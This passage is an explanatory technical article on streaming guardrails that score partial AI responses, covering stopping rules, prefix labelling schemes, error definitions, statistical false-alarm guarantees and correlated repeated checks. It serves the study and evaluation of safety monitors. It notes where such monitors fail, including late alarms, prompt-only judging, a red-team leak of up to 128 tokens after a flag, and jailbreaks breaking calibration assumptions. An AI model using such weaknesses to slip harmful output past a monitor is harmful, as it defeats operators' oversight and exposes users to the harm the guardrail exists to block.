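# Statistical error guarantees for guardrail classifiers that score partial AI outputs

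## What does a guardrail decide before a response is complete?

A large language model generates its response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and most chat products display the tokens as they arrive. A guardrail is a second program, often a smaller language model trained as a classifier, that scores text for harm, such as weapons instructions, abuse, private data, or anything else the operator's policy forbids. Many guardrails classify only finished text. A *streaming guardrail* scores a response repeatedly while the model is generating it, and can stop the generation midway.

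Operators want an error rate for such a monitor that will hold for new responses. Defining what counts as an error takes some care, because the guardrail acts before the response is complete.

### Scores, checks and the stopping rule

The user's prompt is $x$, and the response consists of tokens $o_1, \dots, o_T$. The *prefix* $o_{1:t}$ is the part written so far. At certain points the guardrail runs a *check*. The $k$-th check takes the prompt and the prefix and returns a score $s_k$ between 0 and 1, where higher means more likely unsafe. A *stopping rule* uses the scores so far to decide whether to halt or continue. *FreoStream* (2026) gives the simplest version, in which the guardrail returns a safe-or-unsafe judgement and a continue-or-block action at every token, without access to later tokens.

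The simplest stopping rule has one fixed threshold $\lambda$ and halts at the first check that reaches it:

$$\tau = \min\{k : s_k \ge \lambda\},$$

with $\tau = \infty$ if no check ever does. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, study essentially this rule, though their scale runs the other way and a low score signals danger.

Other rules wait for more evidence. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) let the response run until a preset number of tokens have crossed the threshold. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026), a report by the guardrail's own developers, describes a rule that halts on a single score of at least 0.975 or two consecutive scores of at least 0.70. For the scores 0.72, 0.40, 0.75, 0.71, a plain threshold of 0.70 halts at check 1, a rule that needs two flags in total halts at check 3, and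 the HaloGuard rule halts at check 4. Waiting means that more text is generated before the halt. As *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) points out, a rule that needs $m$ consecutive flagged tokens cannot fire until $m-1$ tokens after the run begins.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Constitutional Classifiers* that once a monitor halts the stream, the user never gets the rest of the response, so no later sentence can clear it. Under the plain threshold, the monitor therefore halts a response exactly when its highest score reaches the threshold, $\max_k s_k \ge \lambda$. An implementation error can delay the halt, as in a red-teaming exercise that Sharma and colleagues ran, where participants could receive up to 128 further tokens after the classifier had flagged the output.

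### What the user has seen when the alarm comes

*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats the timing of checks as a schedule, a list of the tokens at which the guardrail runs. Responses in its latency analysis average 160 tokens in 16 chunks, so depending on the schedule, an average response gets 160 checks (one per token), 16 (one per chunk) or just one.

| Schedule | Checks on a 160-token response | On the user's screen when the alarm comes |
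|---|---|---|
| Every token, displayed at once | 160 | Everything up to roughly the flagged token |
| Every sentence, with a one-sentence buffer | 16 | The sentences that passed earlier checks, without the flagged one |
| Whole response, displayed as generated | 1 | The entire response |
| Whole response, withheld until checked | 1 | Nothing, after a wait for the full generation |

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a system that sends each token immediately to the guardrail, which labels it safe, unsafe or potentially controversial. The two bottom rows show the dilemma that Li and colleagues describe for moderators that need complete text, which must either let harmful text reach users or delay the response for everyone.

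The sentence schedule avoids most of the delay by overlapping the work. While the guardrail checks the prefix up to sentence $i$, the model is already generating sentence $i+1$ into a hidden buffer, and the user gets a sentence only once it has passed. In a simulation by Yu and colleagues, with 36 milliseconds per check, this added 36 milliseconds in total at generation speeds of 20 to 160 tokens a second. Pausing the model for every check would have added 576. (Their "sentences" end at commas as well as full stops, which helps explain why a chunk is only ten tokens long.)

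The buffer covers only the sentence under examination. If the guardrail wrongly passes sentence 3 and flags the response at sentence 5, sentence 3 is already on the screen and nobody can withdraw it. Lenin and colleagues make the same point about their every-token guardrail, and advise operators who cannot tolerate any leakage on the most severe policies to hold back a short stretch of output.

### Already unsafe, or likely to become unsafe?

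Lenin and colleagues give the prefix "To synthesise this compound, you would first need" as an example. It could continue as a refusal, a textbook overview or a detailed procedure. Whether a guardrail should flag it depends on which of two things the guardrail predicts.

*Boundary detection* is the task of deciding whether the prefix is already unsafe. It depends on the *harm onset*, $h$, the point at which a response first breaks the policy. Lenin and colleagues place it at the character where the earliest offending passage begins. If a response opens with a refusal but then supplies the procedure, the onset is where the procedure starts. The synthesis prefix has not reached an onset, so the correct answer is "safe".

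*Forecasting* asks whether the completed response will be unsafe. Let $y=1$ if it will and $y=0$ if it will not. The answer is then a probability, $P(y=1 \mid x, o_{1:t})$. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, estimate something close to it by sampling $M$ continuations $c_1, \dots, c_M$ of a prefix, having a judge model $J$ score each completed text between 0 and 1, and averaging:

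$$\hat v_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} J(x,\, o_{1:t},\, c_m).$$

Their main set-up uses 16 continuations, four from each of four models. Suppose that for the synthesis prefix, six are refusals, seven are overviews and three are procedures, and that the judge gives the procedures 1 and the rest 0. The training target is then $3/16 \approx 0.19$. A boundary detector's target for the same prefix is 0. In training, Sharma and colleagues instead label every prefix with the verdict on the one response it came from, so this prefix gets 1 if that response went on to give the procedure and 0 otherwise.

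Kavumba and colleagues object that inherited labels mark harmless openings such as "I" or "The" as unsafe. The objection holds for any single example but is weaker over a large training set. Both groups train with cross-entropy, which is smallest when the prediction equals the average label among responses that begin the same way. Inherited labels should therefore also produce a forecast, though a noisier one. That forecast will depend on the mix of responses in the training data, much as the sampled forecast depends on which models generate the continuations.

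The choice between the boundary question and the forecasting question affects error rates because the boundary question has an answer at the moment of the check, at least when the policy is clear, while the forecasting question often does not. Even with a perfect forecast of 0.19, halting is wrong for 13 of the 16 continuations and carrying on is wrong for the other three. Waiting for more text would remove that error, which a better classifier would not, but it risks showing the user some of the procedure.

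This difference can be hard to see in common datasets, because the two questions have the same answer throughout any response that is harmful from its first token. In the main training corpus of Lenin and colleagues, 141,599 of 144,721 unsafe responses (98%) are harmful from the first token. In the benchmark Kavumba and colleagues use to measure timing, the first sentence is the one annotated as unsafe in 91% of cases. A good score on such data is therefore weak evidence that a guardrail can locate harm that begins partway through a response.

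### False alarms, misses and late alarms

The unit for counting errors is the whole response, however many checks it received.

- The **false alarm rate** is $P(\tau < \infty \mid y = 0)$, the chance that the monitor halts a safe response at any point before it ends. Yu and colleagues report the same quantity as a "streaming false positive rate". It differs from the *per-check false positive rate*, the chance that one check flags a prefix of a safe response, because every further check is another opportunity to go wrong.
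- The **missed detection rate** is $P(\tau = \infty \mid y = 1)$, the chance that the monitor never halts an unsafe response. One minus this is the **detection rate**, which statisticians call power.
- A **late alarm** is a halt on an unsafe response that comes after the first check whose prefix contains the harm onset.

All three definitions refer to how the response ends. When a guardrail halts a response in live service, nobody finds out how it would have ended, so researchers replay completed, labelled responses to the guardrail piece by piece.

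Two hypothetical guardrails check an unsafe five-sentence response after each sentence. The harm begins in sentence 3, and both guardrails use a threshold of 0.80.

| Check | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix already unsafe? | no | no | yes | yes | yes | |
| Guardrail A | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.85 | – | – | halts at check 3 |
| Guardrail B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.90 | halts at check 5 |

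With a one-sentence buffer, A's user sees no harmful sentences and B's user sees two. B stopped the response only after the model had written all of it. Both guardrails still have a detection rate of 100% on this response, because the usual scoring rule, as stated in *NExT-Guard* (2026), counts a response as flagged if the guardrail triggers at any time.

Kavumba and colleagues found that one version of Qwen3Guard's streaming model caught 89.9% of unsafe responses on time, caught 2.2% late and missed 7.9%, so its 92.1% detection rate includes the late alarms. They count an alarm as on time if it comes by the end of the annotated sentence, and without a buffer the user may have read most of that sentence by then.

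Measures of *detection delay* vary too. Schirmer and colleagues divide the position of the alarm by the length of the response and average over only the unsafe responses that the monitor caught. That gives A a delay of 0.6 and B a delay of 1.0. Because this measures delay from the beginning of the response instead of from harm onset, a guardrail that catches harm in the sentence where it begins still scores 1.0 if that sentence is the last. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* reports the first alarm's lead in tokens, with a negative sign for advance warnings to distinguish them from late detections.

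### What a statistical guarantee states

A false alarm rate of 4% on a test set describes only that test set, while a guarantee is a claim about future responses. A guarantee needs a bound, the probability it limits, and the population of responses it covers. For example, a guarantee could be that the monitor has at most a 5% probability of halting a safe response from the same source as the calibration data.

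The false alarm rate is the probability that the monitor halts a response, given that the response is safe. It differs from the probability that a given alarm is mistaken. If 100 of 10,000 responses are unsafe, a monitor with a 5% false alarm rate halts 495 safe responses and at most 100 unsafe ones, so more than four in five halts are mistakes even though the monitor meets a 5% bound. The rate is also an average over all safe responses, so it depends on their mix of topics and can be much higher for one topic than overall. If nine-tenths of safe responses concern everyday topics, with a false alarm rate of 1%, and one-tenth concern toxicology, with a rate of 41%, the overall rate is 5%.

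Statisticians state the false alarm bound in terms of a *null hypothesis*, a default assumption that a test rejects only when the evidence against it is strong enough. Here the null hypothesis is that the whole response is safe, meaning that its scores come from the distribution that safe responses produce, and halting means rejecting that hypothesis. Schirmer and colleagues use this version, as do the definitions given here. If the null hypothesis were instead "the prefix is still safe", a halt at check 1 in the example above would be a false alarm, whereas it is a success under the whole-response version. Under either version, a bound on false alarms does not limit misses, since a monitor that never halts anything satisfies every such bound.

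To choose $\lambda$, the operator needs a *calibration set*: responses with safety labels, held out from the guardrail's training, on which to see how often each candidate threshold errs. Five hundred responses with 16 checks each amount to 500 observations and not 8,000, since the checks on one response share most of their text. The calibration set is itself a random draw, and an unlucky draw gives a poor threshold. Schirmer and colleagues distinguish two promises on this score. Write $F(\hat\lambda)$ for the true false alarm rate of the chosen threshold, $\alpha$ for the target and $\delta$ for a small tolerated failure probability:

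$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{cal}}[F(\hat\lambda)] \le \alpha \qquad \text{or} \qquad P_{\text{cal}}\big(F(\hat\lambda) \le \alpha\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

The left inequality bounds the false alarm rate averaged over possible calibration sets, while the right one requires the bound to hold for all but a fraction $\delta$ of them. If nine calibration sets in ten lead to a false alarm rate of 4% and the tenth leads to 14%, the average is 5%, so the left inequality holds at $\alpha = 0.05$. The right inequality fails with $\delta = 0.05$, because 10% of calibration sets lead to a rate above the target and only 5% may.

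Both guarantees assume that the calibration responses and the new response are *exchangeable*, meaning that their joint distribution doesn't depend on their order. Suppose we have 19 safe calibration responses and set $\lambda$ just above the highest score that any of them reached. If a new safe response is exchangeable with these, its highest score is equally likely to hold any rank among the 20. The chance that it exceeds the other 19 is therefore at most 1 in 20, so the false alarm rate is at most 5% on average over calibration sets.

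That argument does not depend on the guardrail's accuracy. A guardrail that returned random numbers would have the same bound, but it would catch unsafe responses no more often than it halted safe ones. The scores within a response don't have to be independent or steady either, because the argument reorders only whole responses, not the checks within them. However, it assumes that the new response comes from the same source as the old ones. A new jailbreak (a prompting trick that gets past a model's safeguards) or an update to the underlying model can make that assumption false, even if the guardrail hasn't changed.

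## How well do guardrails judge unfinished text?

A false alarm bound can hold for any guardrail, but the number of unsafe responses a guardrail catches depends on how well it scores prefixes. Its accuracy on finished text is a poor predictor of how well it scores them.

### Classifiers for finished text, run on prefixes

Li and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers on complete responses and tested each one in two ways. In the first, the classifier scored only the finished response. In the second, it scored every successive prefix as though complete, and flagged the response once $k$ tokens had crossed the threshold, with $k$ between 1 and 10 chosen on validation data. The table shows the share of safe responses that each set-up flagged, calculated from their recall figures. The last column shows their own guardrail, the Streaming Content Monitor, which they built on the same models and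 trained to score prefixes.

| Base model | Classifier on finished text | Same classifier on prefixes | Streaming Content Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 3.2% | 12.4% | 3.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 20.8% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 6.7% | 36.8% | 2.3% |

In Li and colleagues' results, the mismatch shows up mostly as false alarms, not as the late stops on harmful responses that they expected. The largest classifier caught 98.4% of harmful responses on prefixes, up from 92.3% on finished text, but it also halted more than a third of the safe ones. Repeated checking can't fully explain the false alarms, since the Streaming Content Monitor also scores every token.

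Guardrails from other developers can fail in the same way. Yu and colleagues tested several on StreamSafe, a dataset they built from responses that include both the model's reasoning and its answer. The version of Qwen3Guard made for finished text reached an F1 of 95.3% on the complete responses. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flagged responses that are unsafe, and recall, or detection rate.) But it flagged 45.4% of the safe responses on at least one prefix. On XSTest, a set of answers to questions that sound dangerous but aren't, that share was only 5.2%. The rates probably differ because reasoning text may discuss a harmful request at length before declining it.

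Li and colleagues needed a label for every token to train their monitor, so they built FineHarm, a dataset of 29,000 prompt-response pairs. They took responses from WildGuard, a public moderation dataset, and added harmful ones from an uncensored model, which three moderation services labelled by majority vote. A language model then judged whether each sentence was harmful. Within harmful sentences, they labelled nouns, verbs and adjectives as harmful and left prepositions and other function words as benign. This method is crude, but it gave better labels than two more direct approaches, one of which was to ask a strong model to pick out the harmful words.

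The monitor learns from these token labels and from the label of the whole response. During training, a second scorer reads the complete text and gives it a harm score $c_{\text{hol}}$. If $c_{\text{tok}}$ is the highest score of any single token, an extra loss term links the two:

$$L_{\text{logic}} = -\log\left(1 - c_{\text{hol}} + c_{\text{hol}}\,c_{\text{tok}}\right).$$

If the whole response scores 0.9 but the highest token score is only 0.2, the loss is $-\log 0.28 \approx 1.27$. Raising the highest token score to 0.9 cuts the loss to 0.09. This term pushes the monitor to flag at least one token in any response that looks harmful as a whole. Without this term, the largest monitor's detection rate fell from 97.2% to 92.4%. The finished monitor runs without the second scorer and halts harmful responses after 18% of their tokens on average.

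The false alarm rates in the last column are probably too low. Li and colleagues kept a benign response only if the language model had passed every sentence in it, which is apparently why the number of benign responses fell from 29,564 to 16,245. They set aside the test data after this filtering, so it excludes benign responses with a suspicious-looking sentence, which are the most likely to set off a streaming guardrail. The same filter affects the results of the calibrated monitors that researchers have since tested on FineHarm.

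### Four ways to label a prefix

Suppose a prefix of a training response ends with "To synthesise this compound, you would first need the following reagents:" and the full response goes on to list the reagents. Of 16 continuations sampled from the prefix, 12 give the procedure and four stop short of giving it. Four guardrails would learn different things from this prefix.

| Source of the label | Guardrail | Label here | What the score estimates |
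|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict on the full response | Constitutional Classifiers | 1 | The share of training responses with this opening that end up unsafe |
| First unsafe token, found by sampling continuations | Qwen3Guard-Stream | 1 if a judge confirms it, otherwise 0 | The chance that the response has passed the point where most continuations are unsafe |
| Average harm of sampled continuations | StreamGuard | 0.75 | The harm a judge would expect in the finished response |
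| Harm onset fixed when the text is written | HaloGuard 2.0 | 0 | The chance that the harmful passage has begun |

A score of 0.75 therefore has four different meanings, and a fixed cut-off such as 0.5 does not mean the same thing in each case. The choice of label also affects how many unsafe responses the guardrail catches and how soon.

Constitutional Classifiers (Sharma et al.) gives each partial output the label of the full response. Of the four approaches, this takes the least labeling work, but the labels are noisy for early tokens, where safe and unsafe responses look alike.

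Qwen3Guard-Stream's boundary comes from a forecast of how the response will continue, although the model is usually called a boundary detector. As Lenin and colleagues describe the method, its developers sample continuations from every prefix and score them with the full-response version of Qwen3Guard. They look for the earliest prefix whose continuations are mostly unsafe, and a language model judge has to confirm it. Tokens before that point are labeled safe, and the rest are labeled unsafe or controversial. These labels don't record how many continuations were unsafe, so a prefix with nine unsafe continuations out of 16 can get the same label as one with 16, while a prefix with seven gets the opposite label.

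StreamGuard, the guardrail of Kavumba and colleagues, instead labels each prefix with the average harm score of its continuations, so its score depends on which models write them. The trained guardrail caught 93.8% of unsafe responses on time when only a Llama model wrote the continuations, but 85.9% when only a Qwen model did. The harm scores come from Qwen3Guard, so nearly all of the labels will miss any type of harm that Qwen3Guard consistently misses. Labelling each prefix with its worst continuation rather than the average raised on-time detection from 92.6% to 95.1%, but it also raised the false alarm rate on XSTest from 4.5% to 6.8%.

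HaloGuard 2.0 does not use sampling. For part of its training data, Lenin and colleagues had a model write a harmless opening and a harmful continuation as separate pieces, so they know exactly where the harm begins. For the larger part, a judge quoted the first offending passage and software located the quote in the response. When a response turns from safe to unsafe, tokens within 16 of that point count three or five times as much as other tokens, depending on the training phase.

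Two further guardrails are designed to derive token labels from response labels alone. Both use the internal activations of the language model they protect, so they only suit operators who can access those activations. *Kelp* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) labels the first ten tokens of every response safe, gives the last ten the label of the whole response, and penalises scores that fall as the response goes on. This assumes that harm follows a harmless opening, which is a poor fit for the main HaloGuard corpus, where nearly all unsafe responses are harmful from the first token.

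Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ADTGuard*, let the guardrail revise its own labels. In the first round of training, every token of a harmful response has the label 1. In later rounds, the places where the previous round's score rose serve as a guess at the onset. If the scores on four tokens were 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8, three-quarters of the rise came at the third token and one-quarter at the fourth, which gives a cumulative profile of 0, 0, 0.75 and 1. The new label is a weighted average of this profile and the old label:

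$$q_t = \beta + (1-\beta)\,c_t,$$

where $c_t$ is the profile and the weight $\beta$ shrinks from round to round. At $\beta = 0.5$ the labels become 0.5, 0.5, 0.875 and 1. The method needs no outside judge, but it has no outside correction either. If the score rises over the first few tokens because the prompt looks dangerous, the revised labels will place the onset there and teach the mistake again.

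### How early, and at what cost in false alarms?

Across five benchmarks, SentGuard, the sentence-by-sentence guardrail of Yu and colleagues, caught an average of 90.5% of unsafe responses within the first two sentences (about 20 tokens), with an average false alarm rate of 7.41%. The false alarm rate ranged from 4.5% on WildGuardTest to 15.2% on Safe-RLHF. On StreamSafe, SentGuard caught 90% of unsafe responses within two sentences, while GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model with no special training for the task, caught 31% at a similar false alarm rate of 7.35%. SentGuard had an advantage because it was trained on StreamSafe's training data.

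Yu and colleagues also trained a version of SentGuard on complete responses only. On WildGuardTest, it caught 61% of harmful responses within two sentences, while the version trained with prefixes caught 89%. They argue that the gain is more than a threshold shift because it persists at later sentences. But a lower threshold would also raise detection at later sentences, and they report no false alarm rates for the version trained without prefixes. It is therefore unclear how much of the gain comes from distinguishing harmful text from safe text more accurately and how much comes from flagging more text overall.

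The timing benchmark that Kavumba and colleagues used has a related weakness. All 813 of its responses are unsafe, so every alarm is correct and precision is always 100%. F1 then depends only on the detection rate $R$, as $2R/(1+R)$, and a guardrail that halted every response would score 100%. StreamGuard's F1 of 97.5% corresponds to a detection rate of 95.1%, three points above that of the comparable Qwen3Guard-Stream model. To show that the higher detection rate didn't come from indiscriminate flagging, Kavumba and colleagues compared false alarm rates on XSTest, which were 4.5% for StreamGuard and 4.6% for Qwen3Guard-Stream. That is reassuring, but XSTest has only about 370 safe responses, and the two guardrails differ in their base models and training data as well as in their labels.

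ResponseGuard shows more clearly the trade-off between stopping harmful answers early and interrupting benign ones. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) describes it as a guardrail for assistants that handle images as well as text, which scores each sentence without writing out any reasoning first. At a threshold of 0.5, it interrupted 95.0% of harmful answers before they finished and withheld 87.7% of the harmful text, but it also interrupted 28.5% of benign answers. Na notes that this threshold favours early interception, unlike the strict operating point, which gives up some detections to keep false alarms rare. Na gives no interruption rate for the strict setting, so the 95.0% can't be taken as the rate ResponseGuard would achieve with few false alarms.

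The same guardrail is well calibrated in the usual sense. When Na grouped its verdicts by confidence, confidence and accuracy differed by 4.3 percentage points on average, and a simple rescaling reduced the gap to 1.5. This calibration applies to single verdicts, so it doesn't limit the false alarm rate over a whole response.

Another limitation of most of these tests is that the responses come from older models or from people, not from the model the guardrail is supposed to protect. Li, Wu and colleagues set out to fix this with StreamGuardBench, which has 268,000 prompt-response pairs from ten open models, so a guardrail for one of these models can be tested on that model's own text. They score each guardrail once by its verdict at the last token and once by whether it flagged any token, which is closer to what a live monitor does. The labels apply to whole responses, though, so the benchmark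 can't show whether a guardrail raised an alarm promptly or late.

### Judging the prompt instead of the response

A guardrail can do well on many benchmarks while using little of the response. If harmful responses in the training data are nearly always harmful from the start, a guardrail can predict them from a suspicious prompt alone. Lenin and colleagues tested for this with 332 matched pairs. Each pair has one prompt and two responses, one that turns harmful midway and one that stays safe. A guardrail handles a pair correctly if it flags the first response and passes the second.

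Their base guardrail, trained on conventional data, flagged only the harmful response in 13.9% of pairs. It flagged both responses in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%. It never flagged only the safe one. Lenin and colleagues take this as a sign that it was judging the prompt, since a guardrail that read the responses would sometimes flag only the safe one by mistake. That argument is weak, because a guardrail that read the responses perfectly would never make that mistake either. Their other evidence is stronger. On the harmful responses, the median first alarm came 40 tokens before the onset of harmful content. In a later intermediate version, 37.4% of the false positives on the benchmarks occurred within the first three tokens of the response, before it had any real content. Because the prompt stays the same throughout, an error of this kind can recur at every check.

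To correct it, they created 106,000 new responses, pairing each safe response with an unsafe one to the same prompt. An early version of this training data raised the matched-pair score to 88%, but average F1 on six benchmarks rose by only 0.16 points. Different models had written the safe and unsafe responses, so the guardrail could partly tell them apart by style. In the final data, one model wrote both the safe and unsafe responses.

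The released guardrail averages the weights of the base model and the corrected one. Its average F1 is 83.6, up from 72.8, but Lenin and colleagues report no matched-pair score for it. The closest evidence, from an earlier round of training, suggests that averaging undoes part of the correction. In that round, the averaged model detected 47.6% of harm onsets, compared with 72.6% for the corrected model alone, even though its F1 was higher (81.0 against 76.3). Choosing a guardrail by its benchmark F1 can therefore favor one that is worse at detecting harm partway through an output.

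### Hand-set stopping rules

Scores can spike on a single token, so developers usually add a rule to ignore isolated spikes. Qwen3Guard-Stream requires two consecutive unsafe tokens, a rule called a *debounce*, which Kavumba and colleagues also adopted. The Streaming Content Monitor's count of $k$ flagged tokens serves a similar purpose. As Li and colleagues raised $k$, precision rose from about 0.84 to 0.98 and recall fell from about 0.99 to 0.91.

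A debounce, which requires several high scores in a row, can't stop a harmful response that is only one token long, and requiring a longer run means missing longer responses too. HaloGuard's rule therefore has two conditions. A single score of 0.975 is meant to catch short, blatant answers, and two consecutive scores of 0.70 are meant to catch harm that builds up gradually. These thresholds are specific to one version of the model. The base guardrail used 0.91 for a single token and 0.86 for three in a row, and the multilingual version has only one condition, three tokens in a row at 0.675 or more.

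Lenin and colleagues chose the two thresholds by trying a grid of values on the same six benchmarks they report. To see how much this inflated the result, they chose the thresholds on one half of each benchmark and scored the guardrail on the other half, and average F1 dropped only from 83.6 to 83.3. This check doesn't measure any inflation from the training data, which they had designed partly around the guardrail's mistakes on these benchmarks.

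Even a perfectly clean F1 would not bound the false alarm rate. F1 combines correct detections (TP), false alarms (FP) and misses (FN) into one number:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}.$$

Many combinations of errors give the same F1 score. HaloGuard's F1 is 83.5 on the Aegis 2.0 benchmark and 83.0 on BeaverTails, but it halts 27.0% of safe responses on Aegis 2.0 and 18.3% on BeaverTails. F1 also depends on how common unsafe responses are. On XSTest, where they are fairly rare, HaloGuard makes less than a third as many errors of either kind as on SafeRLHF, yet its F1 is only 3.7 points higher.

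Reporting the false alarm rate directly would help, but a measured rate doesn't bound the true rate. StreamGuard's 4.5% on about 370 safe XSTest responses is compatible with a true rate of roughly 2.5% to 7%, even for new responses of the same kind. The per-token rate also isn't enough to calculate how much a debounce, which waits for consecutive flags before acting, reduces false alarms, because flags on neighbouring tokens may not be independent. If 1% of tokens are falsely flagged, two given neighbours are both flagged 0.01% of the time when flags are independent, but 0.9% of the time, or 90 times as often, when a flagged token is followed by another nine times in ten.

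The largest uncertainty is which responses the guardrail will score. With its weights and both thresholds unchanged, HaloGuard's false alarm rate ranges from 0% on HarmBench to 27.0% on Aegis 2.0. An operator who uses the published settings could see either rate, or one above 27.0%.

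## How do repeated, correlated checks change the false alarm rate?

A guardrail that wrongly flags 5% of safe prefixes will usually halt more than 5% of safe responses. How many more depends on whether the checks make their mistakes on the same responses or on different ones.

### If the checks were independent

Suppose each check flags a safe response with probability $p$, and the monitor halts at the first flag. The response survives only if all $n$ checks pass it. If the checks err independently, that happens with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the false alarm rate is

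$$F = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p$ at 5%, this gives a false alarm rate of 22.6% for five checks, 40.1% for ten and 64.2% for twenty. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) calculates these rates for monitors of AI agents. A response with 16 sentence checks would have a 56% chance of a false alarm, and one with 160 token checks would almost always trigger a false alarm. Keeping $F$ at 5% would require a false positive rate per check of at most 0.32% with 16 checks, or 0.032% with 160.

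Medical statisticians studied this problem in clinical trials. Doctors want to look at a trial's results as they come in, and each look is another chance to declare a useless treatment effective. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* traces research on this problem through Peter Armitage's work, including a 1969 paper in which Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated how fast the false positive rate grows with repeated tests. In a 1974 note for doctors, McPherson reported that ten unadjusted tests at the 5% level give a false positive rate of nearly 20%.

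That is half of what the formula gives for ten checks. The third column below shows the figures from *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) for trials comparing two equally good treatments.

| Tests or checks, each with a 5% false positive rate | Independent | Accumulating trial data | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 14% | 25% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 19% | 50% |
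| 20 | 64.2% | 25% | 100% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 37% | 100% |

The trial figures are lower because each test reuses all the earlier patients. With equally spaced tests, the correlation between the $i$-th and the later $j$-th test statistic is $\sqrt{i/j}$, which is 0.71 for the fifth and tenth tests and 0.95 for the ninth and tenth. When a test uses mostly the same data as the previous one, it adds little chance of a new false positive. But correlation of this kind only slows the growth in the chance of at least one false positive, which still approaches 100% if testing continues indefinitely.

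Because trial statisticians know this correlation, they can correct for it exactly. Pocock's table allows each of ten tests a false positive rate of 1.06%, about twice the 0.51% that the independence formula would allow. *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, a textbook chapter, calls the standard corrections for multiple testing too conservative because the tests are correlated. In its simulation of 10,000 trials with no treatment effect, ten tests at the usual threshold gave 19% false positives, and Pocock's correction reduced that to 5%.

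An operator can't apply the 1.06% figure to a guardrail, because no formula comparable to $\sqrt{i/j}$ describes how a neural network's scores change from one prefix to the next.

A guardrail that checks more often gets more chances to catch an unsafe response. *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* points out that a researcher who keeps looking at the data likewise becomes more likely to detect a real effect. A higher false alarm rate therefore doesn't by itself show that frequent checking does more harm than good.

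### Bounds that hold under any dependence

Without knowing how the checks depend on each other, one can still bound the false alarm rate. Let $A_k$ be the event that check $k$ flags a safe response, with $P(A_k)=p$ for every $k$. The monitor raises a false alarm if at least one of these events occurs. That is at least as likely as $A_1$ alone, so $F \ge p$. It is also no more likely than the sum of the separate probabilities, which is $np$, and no probability exceeds 1. Therefore

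$$p \;\le\; F \;\le\; \min(1,\,np).$$

The overall false alarm rate depends on how much the checks' flags overlap. Suppose ten checks each flag 50 of 1,000 safe responses, and the monitor halts any response flagged at least once. If all ten checks flag the same 50 responses, the false alarm rate is 5%. If each check flags a different 50, the monitor halts 500 responses and the rate is 50%. Independent checks would halt about 401, so assuming independence is pessimistic but not the worst case. With 20 or more checks that flag different responses, the monitor could halt all 1,000.

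Real checks rarely share the same false positive rate. If check $k$ has rate $p_k$, the chance that at least one check flags a safe response is at least the largest $p_k$ and at most the sum of the rates (or 1, if the sum is larger). The lower bound is why Yu and colleagues can call their streaming false positive rate stricter than the rate on complete responses. Their last check covers the complete response, so any safe response that the guardrail flags when complete also counts as a streaming false positive.

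In the example, the ten checks always produce 500 flags between them, and the dependence only decides how many responses those flags fall on. If $c$ is the average number of flags on a safe response that gets any, then

$$F = \frac{np}{c}.$$

Here $c$ is the average number of flags on a safe response that gets at least one flag. If each check has a 5% false alarm rate, $c$ is about 1.25 for ten independent checks and about 2.6 for ten tests on accumulating trial data. An operator can measure $c$ by running the guardrail on safe responses and letting it continue past the first flag.

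The upper bound also lets an operator set thresholds without knowing the correlation, by choosing them so that the per-check false alarm rates add up to the target. A 5% target split evenly across 16 checks allows about 0.31% per check. This keeps the overall rate within the target but can leave it far below. If the checks nearly always agree, the overall rate will be close to 0.31%, and the operator will miss unsafe responses that could have been caught within the 5% target.

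Splitting the false alarm budget across checks also takes a lot of data. With 160 checks, each is allowed a false alarm rate of 0.031%. To confirm that rate at a single check with 95% confidence, the operator would need about 9,600 safe responses with no flags at that check. Setting the threshold on each response's most suspicious score avoids adding up the rates for individual checks, because a response counts once no matter how many checks flag it.

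### Why a correlation coefficient isn't enough

It would be convenient to measure the correlation between checks and correct the formula accordingly. A simple mixture shows what such a correction would look like. With probability $\rho$, all ten checks on a safe response share one verdict, which is "unsafe" 5% of the time. Otherwise the ten checks err independently. Every check still has a false positive rate of 5%, and the correlation between any two of them is exactly $\rho$. The false alarm rate is

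$$F = \rho\,p + (1-\rho)\left[1-(1-p)^n\right].$$

At $\rho = 0.5$, the false alarm rate across ten checks is $0.5 \times 5\% + 0.5 \times 40.1\% \approx 22.6\%$. Five independent checks would give about the same rate, so the ten checks could be described as having an *effective number* of five.

This number changes with the guardrail's threshold, though. If the operator moves the threshold so that $p$ falls to 1%, the effective number in the same mixture rises to 5.4, and at a $p$ of 20% it is 3.5.

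The pattern of dependence matters even more. Suppose instead that 9.5% of safe responses contain something that can set off the guardrail, such as a quotation from a crime novel. Each check flags such a response with probability 52.5%, independently of the other checks, and never flags any other safe response. The per-check rate is again 5%, since $0.095 \times 0.525 \approx 0.05$, and the correlation between two checks is again 0.5. But the false alarm rate after ten checks is only 9.5%, about the same as for two independent checks. It would still be 9.5% after 160 checks, because the guardrail never flags the other 90.5% of safe responses. The mixture would have reached 52.5% by then.

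Two guardrails can therefore have the same per-check rate and correlation but very different false alarm rates. To measure the false alarm rate, the operator has to replay whole responses and count how many the monitor halts.

### Where the correlation comes from

Successive checks cover much of the same text. For a speed comparison, the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes splitting each response into 32-token chunks and sending everything written so far to the guardrail after each chunk. A 160-token response gets five checks. All five include the first chunk, and four-fifths of the text in the last check was also in the one before.

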